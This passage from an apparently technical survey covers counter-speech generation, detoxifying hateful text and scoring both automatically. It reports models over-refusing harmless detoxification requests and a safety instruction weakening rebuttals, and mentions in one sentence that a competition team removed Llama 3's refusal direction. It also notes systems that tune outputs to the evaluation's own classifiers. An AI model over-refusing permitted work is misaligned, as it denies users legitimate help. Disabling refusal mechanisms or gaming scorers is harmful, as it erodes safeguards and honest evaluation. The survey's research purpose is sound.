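The two set-ups with thread and history received the same information, so an overloaded prompt can't explain the difference. Cima and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the forum exchanges, 19 percent of which were toxic. One tuned model answered a comment with "I don't see how your statement is hateful."

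The moderation column needs careful reading because it counts a reply as showing no sign of moderation if it neither tells the author to do something nor appeals to a norm. "Most Norlanders here have jobs. The council publishes the figures" would be counted this way, though it is decent counter-speech. The prompt asked for a moderator's message, while CONAN's experts wrote rebuttals, so part of the apparent failure comes from this mismatch. Developers tuning a model should use replies written for the role it will play.

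About 90 percent of the untuned replies, however, contained a stock moderation phrase, and raters found them more artificial. Raters found replies expressing trust or anticipation the most persuasive and angry ones the least. Joyful replies did relatively poorly, which is another reason to doubt that joy is a good emotion to steer replies toward.

### Finding evidence before writing

Context helps a model address the right person, but it doesn't supply facts. A model that writes without looking up evidence may fabricate a statistic, which is worse in a public reply than giving no statistic at all. In August 2026, Nath and colleagues published FIRE, which searches for evidence before writing a reply. It divides the work between two agents, each a model with one job in a larger program. Both are copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with no fine-tuning.

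1. A small program called an encoder finds similar messages in a memory of 3,912 annotated examples and guesses the kind of hate: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanisation, or disgust and opinion without a factual claim. This encoder is the only part that Nath and colleagues trained.
2. The first agent reads the message and the examples. It writes down the group attacked, the kind of hate, its reasoning and a search query. If the nearest examples are too mixed, it also gets examples of the second-likeliest kind and must choose between the two.
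3. For misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, the program searches the web. It skips this step for the other two kinds, which offer no claim to check.
4. The second agent writes the reply from the analysis, the examples and any evidence.

The Norland post would probably count as a stereotype, and a sensible query would ask for employment figures.

Nath and colleagues compared FIRE with 28 baselines: four earlier systems, including CoARL and HiPPrO, and six models, each prompted in three ways and also tuned with LoRA. FIRE scored 0.969 for factuality, against 0.810 for the best baseline, a tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Thirty judges preferred FIRE to a tuned Llama 3.1 8B in 86 to 93 percent of comparisons, depending on the question.

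The factuality score exaggerates the advantage over the baselines. A language model checked whether collected evidence supported each reply, but most baselines weren't given that evidence and could lose marks for true statements it didn't cover. For four of the six tuned models, the published factuality score is also identical to another score in the same row, which suggests a copying error.

Removing the web search from FIRE lowered factuality to 0.832, while removing the first agent, which analyses the post before writing begins, lowered it to 0.62. The analysis therefore mattered more than the search. The search can also bring in bad material. In a check of 100 retrieved items, 92 came from institutional or mainstream sources, but even those sources can be irrelevant.

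One published example includes two replies to the claim that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. The tuned Llama's reply was that integration "varies across countries", which partly concedes the point. FIRE's reply gave Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, as a counterexample. That is enough to refute a claim about all Muslims, but it would do little against a claim about most of them.

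### Matching the scope of the stereotype

Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues built that difference into the prompt in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, published in September 2026. They had native speakers label 496 hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian. One label gave the scope of the generalisation:

- Universal: "Every single Norlander is lazy."
- Majority: "Norlanders are lazy", which people usually take to mean most of them.
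- Essentialist: "Laziness is in their blood."

A single hard-working Norlander is enough to refute the first claim. Refuting the second requires figures, and refuting the third requires an argument that a nationality cannot inherit laziness. Another label gave the type of trait, such as economic burden, criminality or low intelligence. A third label marked whether the message stated the stereotype openly.

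Damo and colleagues had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write replies under four conditions. For human evaluation, they chose Ministral (8 billion parameters), which had the best automatic scores. Three native speakers per language rated its replies to 25 messages on a scale of 1 to 5 and voted for their favourites.

| Information in the prompt | English | Spanish | Italian | Votes, of 225 |
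|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 11 |
| Message and implied statement | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 10 |
| Message and labels | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.21 | 71 |
| Message, implied statement and labels | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 133 |

The implied statement is the stereotype in one plain sentence, such as "Norlanders are parasites." Giving the model this statement alone did not reliably help, but the labels helped in every language. In English, the rating for the strength of the argument rose from 3.24 to 4.57 when the model received all the information, while the rating for a respectful tone stayed at about 4.6.

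Some of the gain may come from length. In a published Italian example about abortion, the reply generated with all the information is more than twice as long as the plain one. The factuality rating also counts specific facts whether or not they are true. Another problem is that the labels can make a reply answer an accusation the hateful message didn't make. The same Italian reply denies that women who have abortions are criminals, although the message had only called them a sexist name, probably because of the trait's label, "moral and criminal threat". An operator who borrows this method should describe the accusation in the message's own terms instead of choosing from a fixed list.

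### What safety training does to the replies

Companies train general assistants to refuse harmful requests, typically on examples of such requests paired with refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), models also learn to react to harmless wording in those examples, and then refuse innocent requests that contain it. Requests for counter-speech are especially at risk of being refused this way because they usually have to include the hateful post.

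The closest refusal rates come from detoxification, a related task. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify hateful and offensive posts. The models refused 3 to 32 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These figures include rewrites with unrequested moral advice, so outright refusals must be rarer. Posts about nationality were over-represented among the refusals by a factor of 1.63, followed by posts about religion and politics. Swearing mattered less, and in one dataset only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any. A model could therefore plausibly refuse the Norland post, which attacks a nationality without swearing. The nine models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, so the rates for current assistants may be quite different.

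A model can also reply without engaging with the abuse. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes an assistant's response to an insult containing a slur for disabled people. The assistant acknowledged that the writer might be upset and offered help with "questions or tasks", but it neither mentioned the slur nor explained why it would not engage. That may be acceptable when the assistant itself is being insulted, but it would be useless as a public reply.

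In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) measured how safety instructions affect the arguments in counter-speech. They had the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, which seemed to have had no safety training, reply to 227 posts from a white-supremacist forum. They tested each set-up with and without a standing instruction to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". Seventeen volunteers with graduate-level education rated the replies from 1 to 5.

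Argument strength averaged 3.04 with the safety instruction and 3.38 without it. Ratings for a suitable, polite style were almost the same in both conditions. In one pair of replies, the one generated with the instruction called the post harmful and urged readers to "strive towards" a more just society, while the one generated without it disputed the post's claim that Black people are uncivilised.

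This experiment tested a safety instruction, not safety training, on one small model, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a 2026 assistant. Bonaldi and colleagues don't recommend removing safeguards, and their results suggest a milder remedy, which is to make the prompt more precise. When the prompt gave no particular target, the safety instruction lowered the argument rating from 3.53 to 2.78. When the prompt told the model to focus only on the implied statement, the drop was smaller, from 3.48 to 3.27.

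In 2026, Damo and colleagues found no such benefit from the implied statement, possibly because they only listed it as background in their prompt, whereas the 2024 prompt included an instruction to attack it.

### Repairing a prompt

*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) uses a typical prompt for requesting a named strategy. The prompt defines counter-speech, gives several examples, each with a comment, a strategy and a reply, and ends with the new comment and the desired strategy. Prompting is the cheapest of the five routes, and an operator can change the strategy for each post. However, *Guardians and Offenders*, a 2025 survey of harmful content and language models, reports that models struggle with humour and rhetorical replies.

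Naming a strategy doesn't tell the model what to argue against. Suppose an operator pastes in the Norland post with this request:

> Write a short, polite reply to this hateful post. Do not insult anyone.

A model might well answer, "I understand that you're frustrated, but it's important to treat everyone with respect. Let's work together towards a more inclusive community." This reply does everything the operator asked, but it doesn't mention Norlanders or work, so a bystander who half believes the post would learn nothing from the reply.

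Adding "be more persuasive" would probably produce a longer version of the same reply. The repair is to supply what the model would otherwise have to guess:

> Write a reply of at most two sentences for bystanders who may believe this post.
>
> Claim to answer: Norlanders in general come here to live at other people's expense.
>
> Strategy: facts. Evidence: last year 71 percent of working-age Norlanders in this town had a job, compared with 73 percent of all residents (council figures).
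>
> Answer that claim directly. Use no facts except these, don't repeat the insult, and don't deny accusations that the post doesn't make.

A good reply would then be, "The council's figures don't fit the idea that Norlanders live off everyone else. Last year 71 percent of working-age Norlanders had a job, compared with 73 percent across the whole town."

Stating the claim gives the reply a target, and "in general" shows that one example of a hard-working Norlander won't be enough to rebut it. With the evidence supplied, the model doesn't need to invent a number, and the last line helps prevent the kind of leak seen in the abortion example. If the reply were for Norlanders reading the thread, the operator would change the audience and the strategy, and could leave out the figures. Either way, someone has to check the evidence before posting, because a wrong number would make it easy for the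 post's author to dismiss the whole reply.

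## Rewriting a toxic message in neutral words

Text detoxification rewrites a toxic message instead of answering it, and it works well for a rude complaint. "The bloody council has lost my form again, you useless idiots" can become "The council has lost my form again, and I'm fed up," which keeps the complaint and some of the annoyance. But even careful human rewrites usually lose a little feeling. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which a language model compared 600 toxic French comments with a linguist's rewrites. The model rated 11 percent of the rewrites as the same in content, 62 percent as slightly changed in tone and 24 percent as less emotional.

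### When the hateful claim is the content

The Norland post, by contrast, is still prejudiced without the insult. Removing the prejudiced claim as well would change the post's meaning, but a rewrite that keeps the claim only makes it more presentable. That rewrite may do more harm than the original if it gets past a toxicity filter or bystanders take it for a reasonable opinion.

In published examples, some rewrites remain contemptuous and others lose the original meaning. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to remove hate speech from Tatar text but keep the meaning. One example in the prompt turns "Only the grave can fix animals like that!" into "Nothing can fix people like that!", which is less violent but just as contemptuous. In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022)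 show that their system removed "black" from a complaint about "so many black people around", which turned a racist remark into one about crowding.

Dataset builders often find toxic messages that can't be rewritten in neutral words because nothing would be left without the toxic part. For a Japanese dataset, a native speaker went through 3,488 possibly toxic sentences and could rewrite only 600, mostly for this reason. For a French dataset, a language model screened the comments first and rejected about half of the highly toxic ones, compared with 22 percent of the milder ones. Systems trained and tested on the remaining messages have mostly seen those that are easier to rewrite.

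The TextDetox competition admits only openly obscene or offensive sentences and tries to keep out hateful ones. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) excludes messages that directly insult people or groups. The boundary is loose in practice. For example, one pair in the raters' instructions changes "an arse hole" to "an unpleasant person", which still insults the person addressed.

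A usable tool must therefore be able to decline to rewrite a message, so that one like the Norland post goes to a moderator or a counter-speaker. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) also recommends offering rewrites as suggestions rather than enforcing them. The person complaining about the council, for example, may welcome a calmer draft before posting.

### Deleting and replacing words

The simplest method deletes every word on a list of abusive terms. It needs no training, but the lists vary greatly in length between languages. TextDetox's lists have about 141,000 entries for Russian, 3,390 for English and 133 for Hindi, partly because some languages have many more forms of each word. Deletion also damages sentences. Removing "idiots" from "you useless idiots" leaves "you useless", which is neither polite nor grammatical. In 2024, raters judged that the English output kept the original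 meaning in only 63 percent of cases.

Masking and replacing is a gentler method, in which a program hides the words that seem toxic and a language model fills the gaps. CondBERT, a 2021 system, uses a classifier to choose which words to hide. The classifier gives each word a fixed toxicity weight, so CondBERT can miss a word that is offensive only in context.

MaRCo uses an expert and an anti-expert to find those words. Hallinan and colleagues trained the expert on a million non-toxic comments and the anti-expert on 100,000 openly toxic ones. The program hides one word at a time, and both models predict what belongs in the gap. If their predictions are $P^+$ and $P^-$, the distance at word $i$ is

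$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^+ \,\|\, P^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^- \,\|\, P^+)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_x A(x)\log\frac{A(x)}{B(x)}$. The program divides each distance by the sentence's average and masks the words above a threshold.

Suppose only two words, "local" and "stupid", could fill the gap in "the ___ council". The expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the anti-expert gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The distance between the two predictions is 0.91. At a harmless position, the expert might give two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the anti-expert 0.5 and 0.5, a distance of only 0.02.

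MaRCo then rewrites the whole sentence, steering the base model with the expert and anti-expert much as DExperts does. The base model takes the original sentence as input, while the other two take the masked version. If the expert's and anti-expert's predictions differ strongly, they can override the original word. Otherwise, the base model usually copies it, so a wrongly masked word can survive.

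The table gives average Perspective API toxicity scores for three test sets. ParaGeDi, the other baseline, steers a paraphrasing model the way GeDi steers ordinary text generation.

| Test set | Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes from a blog about microaggressions | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| Reddit posts about microaggressions | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
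| Hate speech written to fool a classifier | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

MaRCo leads only slightly here. Human raters saw a larger difference, picking its rewrite as less toxic about twice as often as a rival's. But Hallinan and colleagues asked them only about toxicity and grammar, so a rewrite could win by dropping the speaker's point. In one example, "Just talk like a white person" becomes "Just talk like a good person." The rewrite removes the racial reference but gives different advice, and a moderator who saw only the rewrite would not know what the speaker had said.

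### Training on pairs

A model can also learn from pairs of toxic messages and human rewrites. ParaDetox, published in 2022, made this practical by dividing the work into three small tasks:

1. One worker rewrites the message politely, or skips it if that is impossible.
2. Other workers check whether the two versions mean the same.
3. Others check whether the rewrite is still offensive.

The TextDetox 2024 organisers had 11,939 English and 8,500 Russian training pairs of this kind. They adapted the procedure to seven more languages, with 1,000 pairs in each, including 600 for testing. In the 2025 edition, they told annotators to delete words only as a last resort.

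The most widely used model trained on such pairs is a version of mT0-XL, a multilingual model with about 3.7 billion parameters. A team called SmurfCat trained it for TextDetox 2024, first on human and translated pairs and then on preferences between better and worse rewrites.

Human-written pairs are scarce in most languages, so developers also make synthetic ones by translating existing pairs, or by having a large model rewrite toxic messages and then filtering the results. The evidence for model-written pairs is mixed. Alimova and colleagues cite a study in which these pairs worked better than a similar number of human-written ones. But a 2025 team that trained on human and synthetic pairs together scored 0.628 on the competition's main measure, below the 0.675 of SmurfCat's older model. The team behind the French test set tried model-written drafts but dropped them because they biased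 the annotation. The Hebrew team kept such drafts but had native speakers correct them, checking for rewrites that were too soft, left something out or added information.

Adding training and processing steps to a good model can also make it worse. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from SmurfCat's model. They trained it further, marked listed toxic words in each message, and ran the model again on any output that a classifier still labelled toxic. Their average score was 0.612, compared with 0.675 for the model they started from. In English, non-toxicity hardly changed, but similarity of meaning and fluency fell.

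### Prompting a general model

Prompting needs at most a few example pairs. A basic prompt to GPT-4 scored 0.637 in 2025 on the nine languages with training data, somewhat below SmurfCat's model. The MetaDetox team scored 0.685 with DeepSeek by adding examples and step-by-step reasoning, generating several rewrites, and choosing among them by toxicity and similarity. That practically tied with the best trained system, so developers who can't train a model can still do well.

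The system with the highest average score from human raters in 2024 used Llama 3 70B with ten examples in the prompt. To keep the model from refusing, the team removed the internal direction associated with refusals. For Amharic, the team used a trained mT0 model instead.

### The joint score

TextDetox ranks systems by a joint score. For $n$ messages it is

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TOX}_i \cdot \mathrm{SIM}_i \cdot \mathrm{FL}_i$$

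with each part between 0 and 1. Despite its name, a high $\mathrm{TOX}$ means that a classifier considers the rewrite non-toxic. $\mathrm{SIM}$ measures similarity of meaning by turning sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing them. $\mathrm{FL}$ stands for fluency. In 2024, similarity compared the rewrite only with the original message, and fluency was the overlap in characters with a human rewrite. In 2025 similarity took account of the human rewrite too, and fluency came from xCOMET, a model designed for judging translations.

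Multiplying the component scores stops a system from getting a high combined score by doing well on only one of them, but systems that fail in very different ways can still get the same combined score. The scores below are invented.

| Version of the complaint | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council has lost my form again, and I'm fed up." | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
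| "The council has lost my form again, you useless idiots." | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| "Some things could be better." | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The second version keeps the insult and the third has lost the complaint, yet they score almost the same.

The invented numbers are realistic. In the 2025 results, unchanged copies of toxic messages averaged 0.53 for non-toxicity in English and 0.74 in Italian. Similarity is scored just as leniently. One Tatar baseline, which translated messages into English and back, averaged 0.49 for similarity, although a language-model judge found that fewer than a tenth of its rewrites kept the meaning.

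This affects real comparisons. In Arabic, copying every message unchanged scored 0.564, and a team that prompted DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.589. The judge scored them much further apart, at 0.446 and 0.720, and rated most of the DeepSeek rewrites as keeping the meaning.

An older version of the score avoids some of this. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) scores each part as either 0 or 1, so the total is the share of rewrites that pass all three tests. With sensible pass marks, both bad versions of the complaint would get 0. Anyone who uses the newer score should at least look at its three parts separately.

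### How well the score matches human judgement

The 2024 competition is the best test of such rewriting because crowd-workers rated rewrites of 100 messages per language. They compared the offensiveness of each rewrite with that of the original, judged whether the two meant the same thing, and rated fluency. The human joint score is the product of these three ratings.

For English, the automatic and human scores hardly agree. The team that raters placed first, at 0.907, had an automatic score of only 0.41. Word deletion had a higher automatic score, 0.45, but raters gave it 0.47. An unchanged copy would get about 0.5 from raters, since a tie on offensiveness counts as half, so deletion may have been no better than leaving the message alone. Across the 20 English systems, the published results give a rank correlation of about 0.15 between the two scores, where 1 would mean the same order and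 0 no relation.

The winning English team prompted the chatbot Kimi, whose free rewording shared fewer characters with the human rewrites. In Chinese, the main problem was the classifier, which gave the human rewrites 0.27 for non-toxicity and pulled their joint score down to 0.20, while raters gave them 0.93.

The automatic score agrees with human raters much better when averaged over all nine languages, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 across the 18 systems that covered every language. The score can therefore separate generally strong systems from weak ones, but it is a poor guide for choosing among good systems in English. SmurfCat ranked first on the automatic score, with 0.523, and second with raters. It chose its final rewrites using toxicity and similarity models, which probably helped its automatic score more than its real quality.

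### The 2025 competition and the gap between languages

TextDetox 2025 added Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), Japanese and Tatar, without training pairs for any of them. The system described in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* ranked first on both the nine older languages, averaging 0.685, and the six new ones, averaging 0.643. It used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, tuned with LoRA. Its prompt listed the toxic words, gave the three most similar training examples, and told the model to work out the neutral content before rewriting. The paper also describes choosing among three rewrites by comparing them with a human one, but a moderator can't do this for a new message because it has no human rewrite.

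Raw scores are hard to compare between languages because the score for an unchanged copy of the toxic message varies so much from one language to another. The last column below shows how far GemDetox moved from the copy's score towards the human score.

| Language | Unchanged copy | Word deletion | GPT-4 | GemDetox | Human rewrite | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.708 | 0.734 | 0.822 | 81% |
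| French | 0.447 | 0.518 | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.905 | 78% |
| German | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.936 | 62% |
| Arabic | 0.564 | 0.611 | 0.603 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 50% |
| Chinese | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.513 | 0.618 | 0.850 | 38% |
| Hinglish | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.333 | 0.511 | 0.781 | 25% |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.573 | 0.468 | 0.556 | 0.825 | 15% |
| Amharic | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.446 | 0.742 | −5% |

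The gap is larger than the averages suggest. In Amharic, both the overall winner and GPT-4 scored below a program that leaves every message unchanged. GPT-4 also scored below it in Tatar and Hinglish. Systems did better in French, which had no official training pairs, than in German, so how much of a language a model saw in its general training data may matter more than 400 official pairs.

Some of the Amharic failure probably comes from how the outputs were scored. The 2025 organisers also had a language model judge 100 messages per language, and it gave GemDetox 0.61 in Amharic against 0.38 for the copy. They had trained this judge, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on earlier human ratings of meaning and toxicity. None of the models they tried reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings of fluency, so they kept the automatic measure for that. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025)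 similarly reports that GPT-4's fluency ratings correlated with human ones at only 0.16 for detoxification, compared with 0.43 for changing the sentiment of English text.

The judge also scored several systems above the human rewrites. In Hebrew, the human rewrites scored 0.53 and GemDetox scored 0.68, mainly because the judge marked 42 percent of the human rewrites as changing the meaning. The judge's training ratings included no Hebrew, so this is weak evidence that GemDetox did better. People did not rate the 2025 entries.

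### Tatar and the commercial models

Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, was still difficult for newer models in 2026. Alimova and colleagues gave several of these models the same English instructions with Tatar examples. They tested the models on the competition's 600 messages and on 701 new ones, and compared the results with those of their own system, Tatoxa.

| System | Joint score, competition set | Joint score, new set |
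|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.539 | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| Word deletion | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Human rewrite | 0.825 | 0.854 |

On the competition set, deleting words scored higher than either GPT-5 Chat or Claude Opus 4.6. The two models removed the abuse more thoroughly but changed more of the rest of the message, possibly because they handle Tatar slang poorly. On the new set, both models clearly beat deletion and Claude came within 0.02 of Tatoxa, so the paper's conclusion that commercial models can't do the task effectively seems too strong.

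Some of Tatoxa's lead also comes from optimising for the test. Tatoxa writes 180 versions of each message and keeps the one with the best combined score for neutrality and similarity. It appears to score them with the same toxicity classifier as the final evaluation, and it uses the same embedding model. The commercial models had no such selection step.

The findings on training data are more useful for other small languages. Alimova and colleagues translated Russian pairs into Tatar, kept 38,380 whose meaning seemed to survive translation, and trained mT0-XL on most of them. In a separate experiment, they tuned SmurfCat's model on 400 pairs from one language at a time and tested it on the new Tatar set. The model scored 0.560 with Tatar pairs, 0.557 with French, 0.490 with Russian and 0.479 with English. Adding more Russian or English pairs helped only up to about 5,000 or 7,000. Translating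 the pairs first therefore looks more promising than training on pairs in a foreign language, though Tatar speakers would still need to rate the rewrites before anyone relied on them.

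## Automatic scores: overlap with reference replies and toxicity classifiers

A reply generator can produce thousands of drafts, too many to read, so developers score them mostly with two kinds of program. Overlap measures compare a draft with a reference reply, which a person wrote to the same post. Attribute classifiers estimate from the draft alone how toxic, polite or joyful it is. Both are cheap and fast, but neither usually takes the hateful post as input.

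### Measuring overlap

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it is the most widely used measure. BLEU-2 counts matching words and word pairs:

$$\mathrm{BLEU\text{-}2} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the draft's words that match, $p_2$ is the share of its word pairs that match, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the draft and the reference. The first factor lowers the score of a draft that is shorter than its reference. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

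BLEU measures how much of the draft matches, but not how much of the reference the draft covers. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, proposed a measure that gives most of the weight to coverage. It also matches synonyms and different forms of a word:

$$\mathrm{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

$P$ is the share of the draft's words that match, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that match. The $m$ matches form $k$ unbroken runs. Scattered matches form more runs, which lowers the score.

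ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, also mainly measures coverage. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure the share of the reference's words and word pairs that appear in the draft. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Suppose the reference reply to the Norland post is "Please do not use such language. Most Norlanders have jobs." One system copies the stock first sentence and writes, "Please do not use such language. It hurts other people." Another writes, "The council's figures show that Norlanders work like everyone else." All three texts have ten words.

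| Measure | Stock reply | Reply in new words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.58 | 0 |
| METEOR | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0 |

The stock reply shares six of its ten words and five of its nine word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 5/9}$. The other reply shares only the word "Norlanders", and because it shares no word pairs, its BLEU-2 score is zero. Yet it makes the reference's only argument and adds evidence, while a bystander would learn nothing about Norlanders from the stock reply.

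Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to solve this problem by comparing meanings. A language model called BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, that depends on the words around it. The program then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. With $x_i$ for the reference's vectors and $\hat x_j$ for the draft's, all scaled to length 1, the score is

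$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j x_i^{\top}\hat x_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat x|}\sum_j \max_i x_i^{\top}\hat x_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This helps with paraphrases. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", although the second is closer in meaning.

In the Norland example, BERTScore can give partial credit for "work" as a match for "jobs", but it can still give the stock reply a higher recall, $R$, than the reply in new words. Suppose that, for the stock reply, the six copied words each have a similarity of 0.95 and the other four words of the reference each have 0.5. Its recall is then 0.77. If the reply in new words scores 0.9 for "Norlanders", 0.8 for "jobs", 0.6 each for "most" and "have", and 0.5 for each of the other six words, its recall is 0.59.

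Raw BERTScores are also misleadingly high, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, which subtracts $b$, the average score of random sentence pairs, from the raw score and divides the result by $1-b$. If random pairs average 0.85, a raw score of 0.88 becomes 0.20.

The evidence for these measures comes mostly from other tasks. Banerjee and Lavie found that the average METEOR scores of seven Chinese-to-English translation systems had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, compared with 0.82 for BLEU. Even in translation, METEOR was much less reliable for individual sentences, where its correlation was only 0.33. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translation and image captions.

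In both tasks, the source sentence or picture largely determines what a good output should contain. In counter-speech, however, a fact, a question and a message of support can all be good replies to the same post without sharing any content. More references help, but they can't cover every good reply.

### Copying, novelty and diversity

GPS's high BLEU-2 score on CONAN, which it probably got by retrieving old replies, is an example of this problem. Saha and colleagues also compared GPS with DialoGPT on METEOR, diversity and fluency.

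| Score | GPS | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 41.5 | 12.7 |
| METEOR | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Novelty | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Diversity | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Novelty measures how far each reply differs from the most similar text in the training data:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \max_j J(s_i, c_j)\right), \qquad J(a,b) = \frac{|a \cap b|}{|a \cup b|}$$

$J$ is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words they contain in total. If the Norland reference were in the training data, the stock reply would share six of 14 distinct words with it and have a novelty of at most 0.57. The average GPS reply has a novelty of 0.18, which is much closer to a copy.

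METEOR ranks the two systems in the opposite order on all three datasets, including CONAN. This is odd, because a system that often reproduces its references should do well on METEOR too. One possible explanation is that Saha and colleagues used different sets of references for the two measures. An English CONAN message has about nine human replies. Copying any of them earns a high score if they all count as references, but usually a low score if only one does.

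The original 2021 evaluation of GPS gave it a BLEU-2 score of only 7.1 out of 100 on CONAN. A different split of the data or a different choice of references could explain much of the gap. BLEU scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same test messages, references and scoring program.

Diversity uses the same formula as novelty but compares each reply with the system's other replies, so a system that gives everyone the same answer scores low. Other papers use distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of pairs, or the entropy of the word pairs, which is high when many pairs occur about equally often.

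Unusual text gets high scores on all of these measures, whether or not it makes sense. The "mwahaha" reply quoted earlier would probably score high on novelty. A developer can raise both novelty and diversity just by raising the temperature, so these scores need to be paired with a measure of fluency.

GPS leads on fluency partly because it discards candidates using a grammar classifier trained for the same purpose as the one that scored it. Neither a grammar classifier nor perplexity, the other common fluency measure, can detect that a well-formed reply is about the wrong group.

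Which model ranks first can depend on the score used. In the *CrowdCounter* (2024) tests, Flan-T5 did best on METEOR, two measures of diversity and a measure of language quality. Llama models did best on novelty and on BLEURT, a similarity measure trained on human ratings. DialoGPT did best on counter-argument quality, as scored by a classifier.

### When controller and scorer share their errors

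Attribute classifiers don't need reference replies, and they are the obvious way to check whether a politeness control produced polite text. But if the controller and the classifier learned from similar labels, they probably share some mistakes, and a system can get a better score by exploiting those mistakes.

If the word "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive training comments, a classifier trained on them may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. A controller trained on the same comments would steer replies away from the word, and the classifier would score those replies as less toxic. Someone reading only the scores would not notice that the system had become worse at defending Muslims.

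Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop in research that used Perspective API. Researchers used its scores to label training data, tested models on benchmarks it had also labelled, and then used it to grade the results. Hartmann and colleagues include DExperts in the loop, though its case is milder because it was trained on comments with human labels. Those labels still came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective.

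Saha and colleagues took more care to separate training from scoring. They trained their toxicity controller on data from a Jigsaw competition too, but scored toxicity with a classifier trained on a separate hate-speech dataset. They also used different datasets for the emotion controllers and the emotion scorer. This makes the evaluation less circular but doesn't ensure that the scorers are accurate, and on CONAN their human raters disagreed with the emotion scorer about joy.

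### What raters found after detoxification

Two studies from 2021 tested what happens when developers push a toxicity score very low. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked at DeepMind with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 XL. They tried three methods:

- They removed web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data. The strictest filter kept only 22 percent of the pages.
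- They generated up to four outputs and returned the first one that a separate toxicity classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic of the four.
- They steered the model with PPLM.

The table uses the standard measure from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25.

| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
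| Strictest data filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Choosing among outputs | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Welbl and colleagues then had 49 people rate 300 continuations from each system, with at least three raters per text. On average, the human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But the raters disagreed with Perspective scores above 0.75, and after strong detoxification most of the high-scoring texts were false positives. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay".

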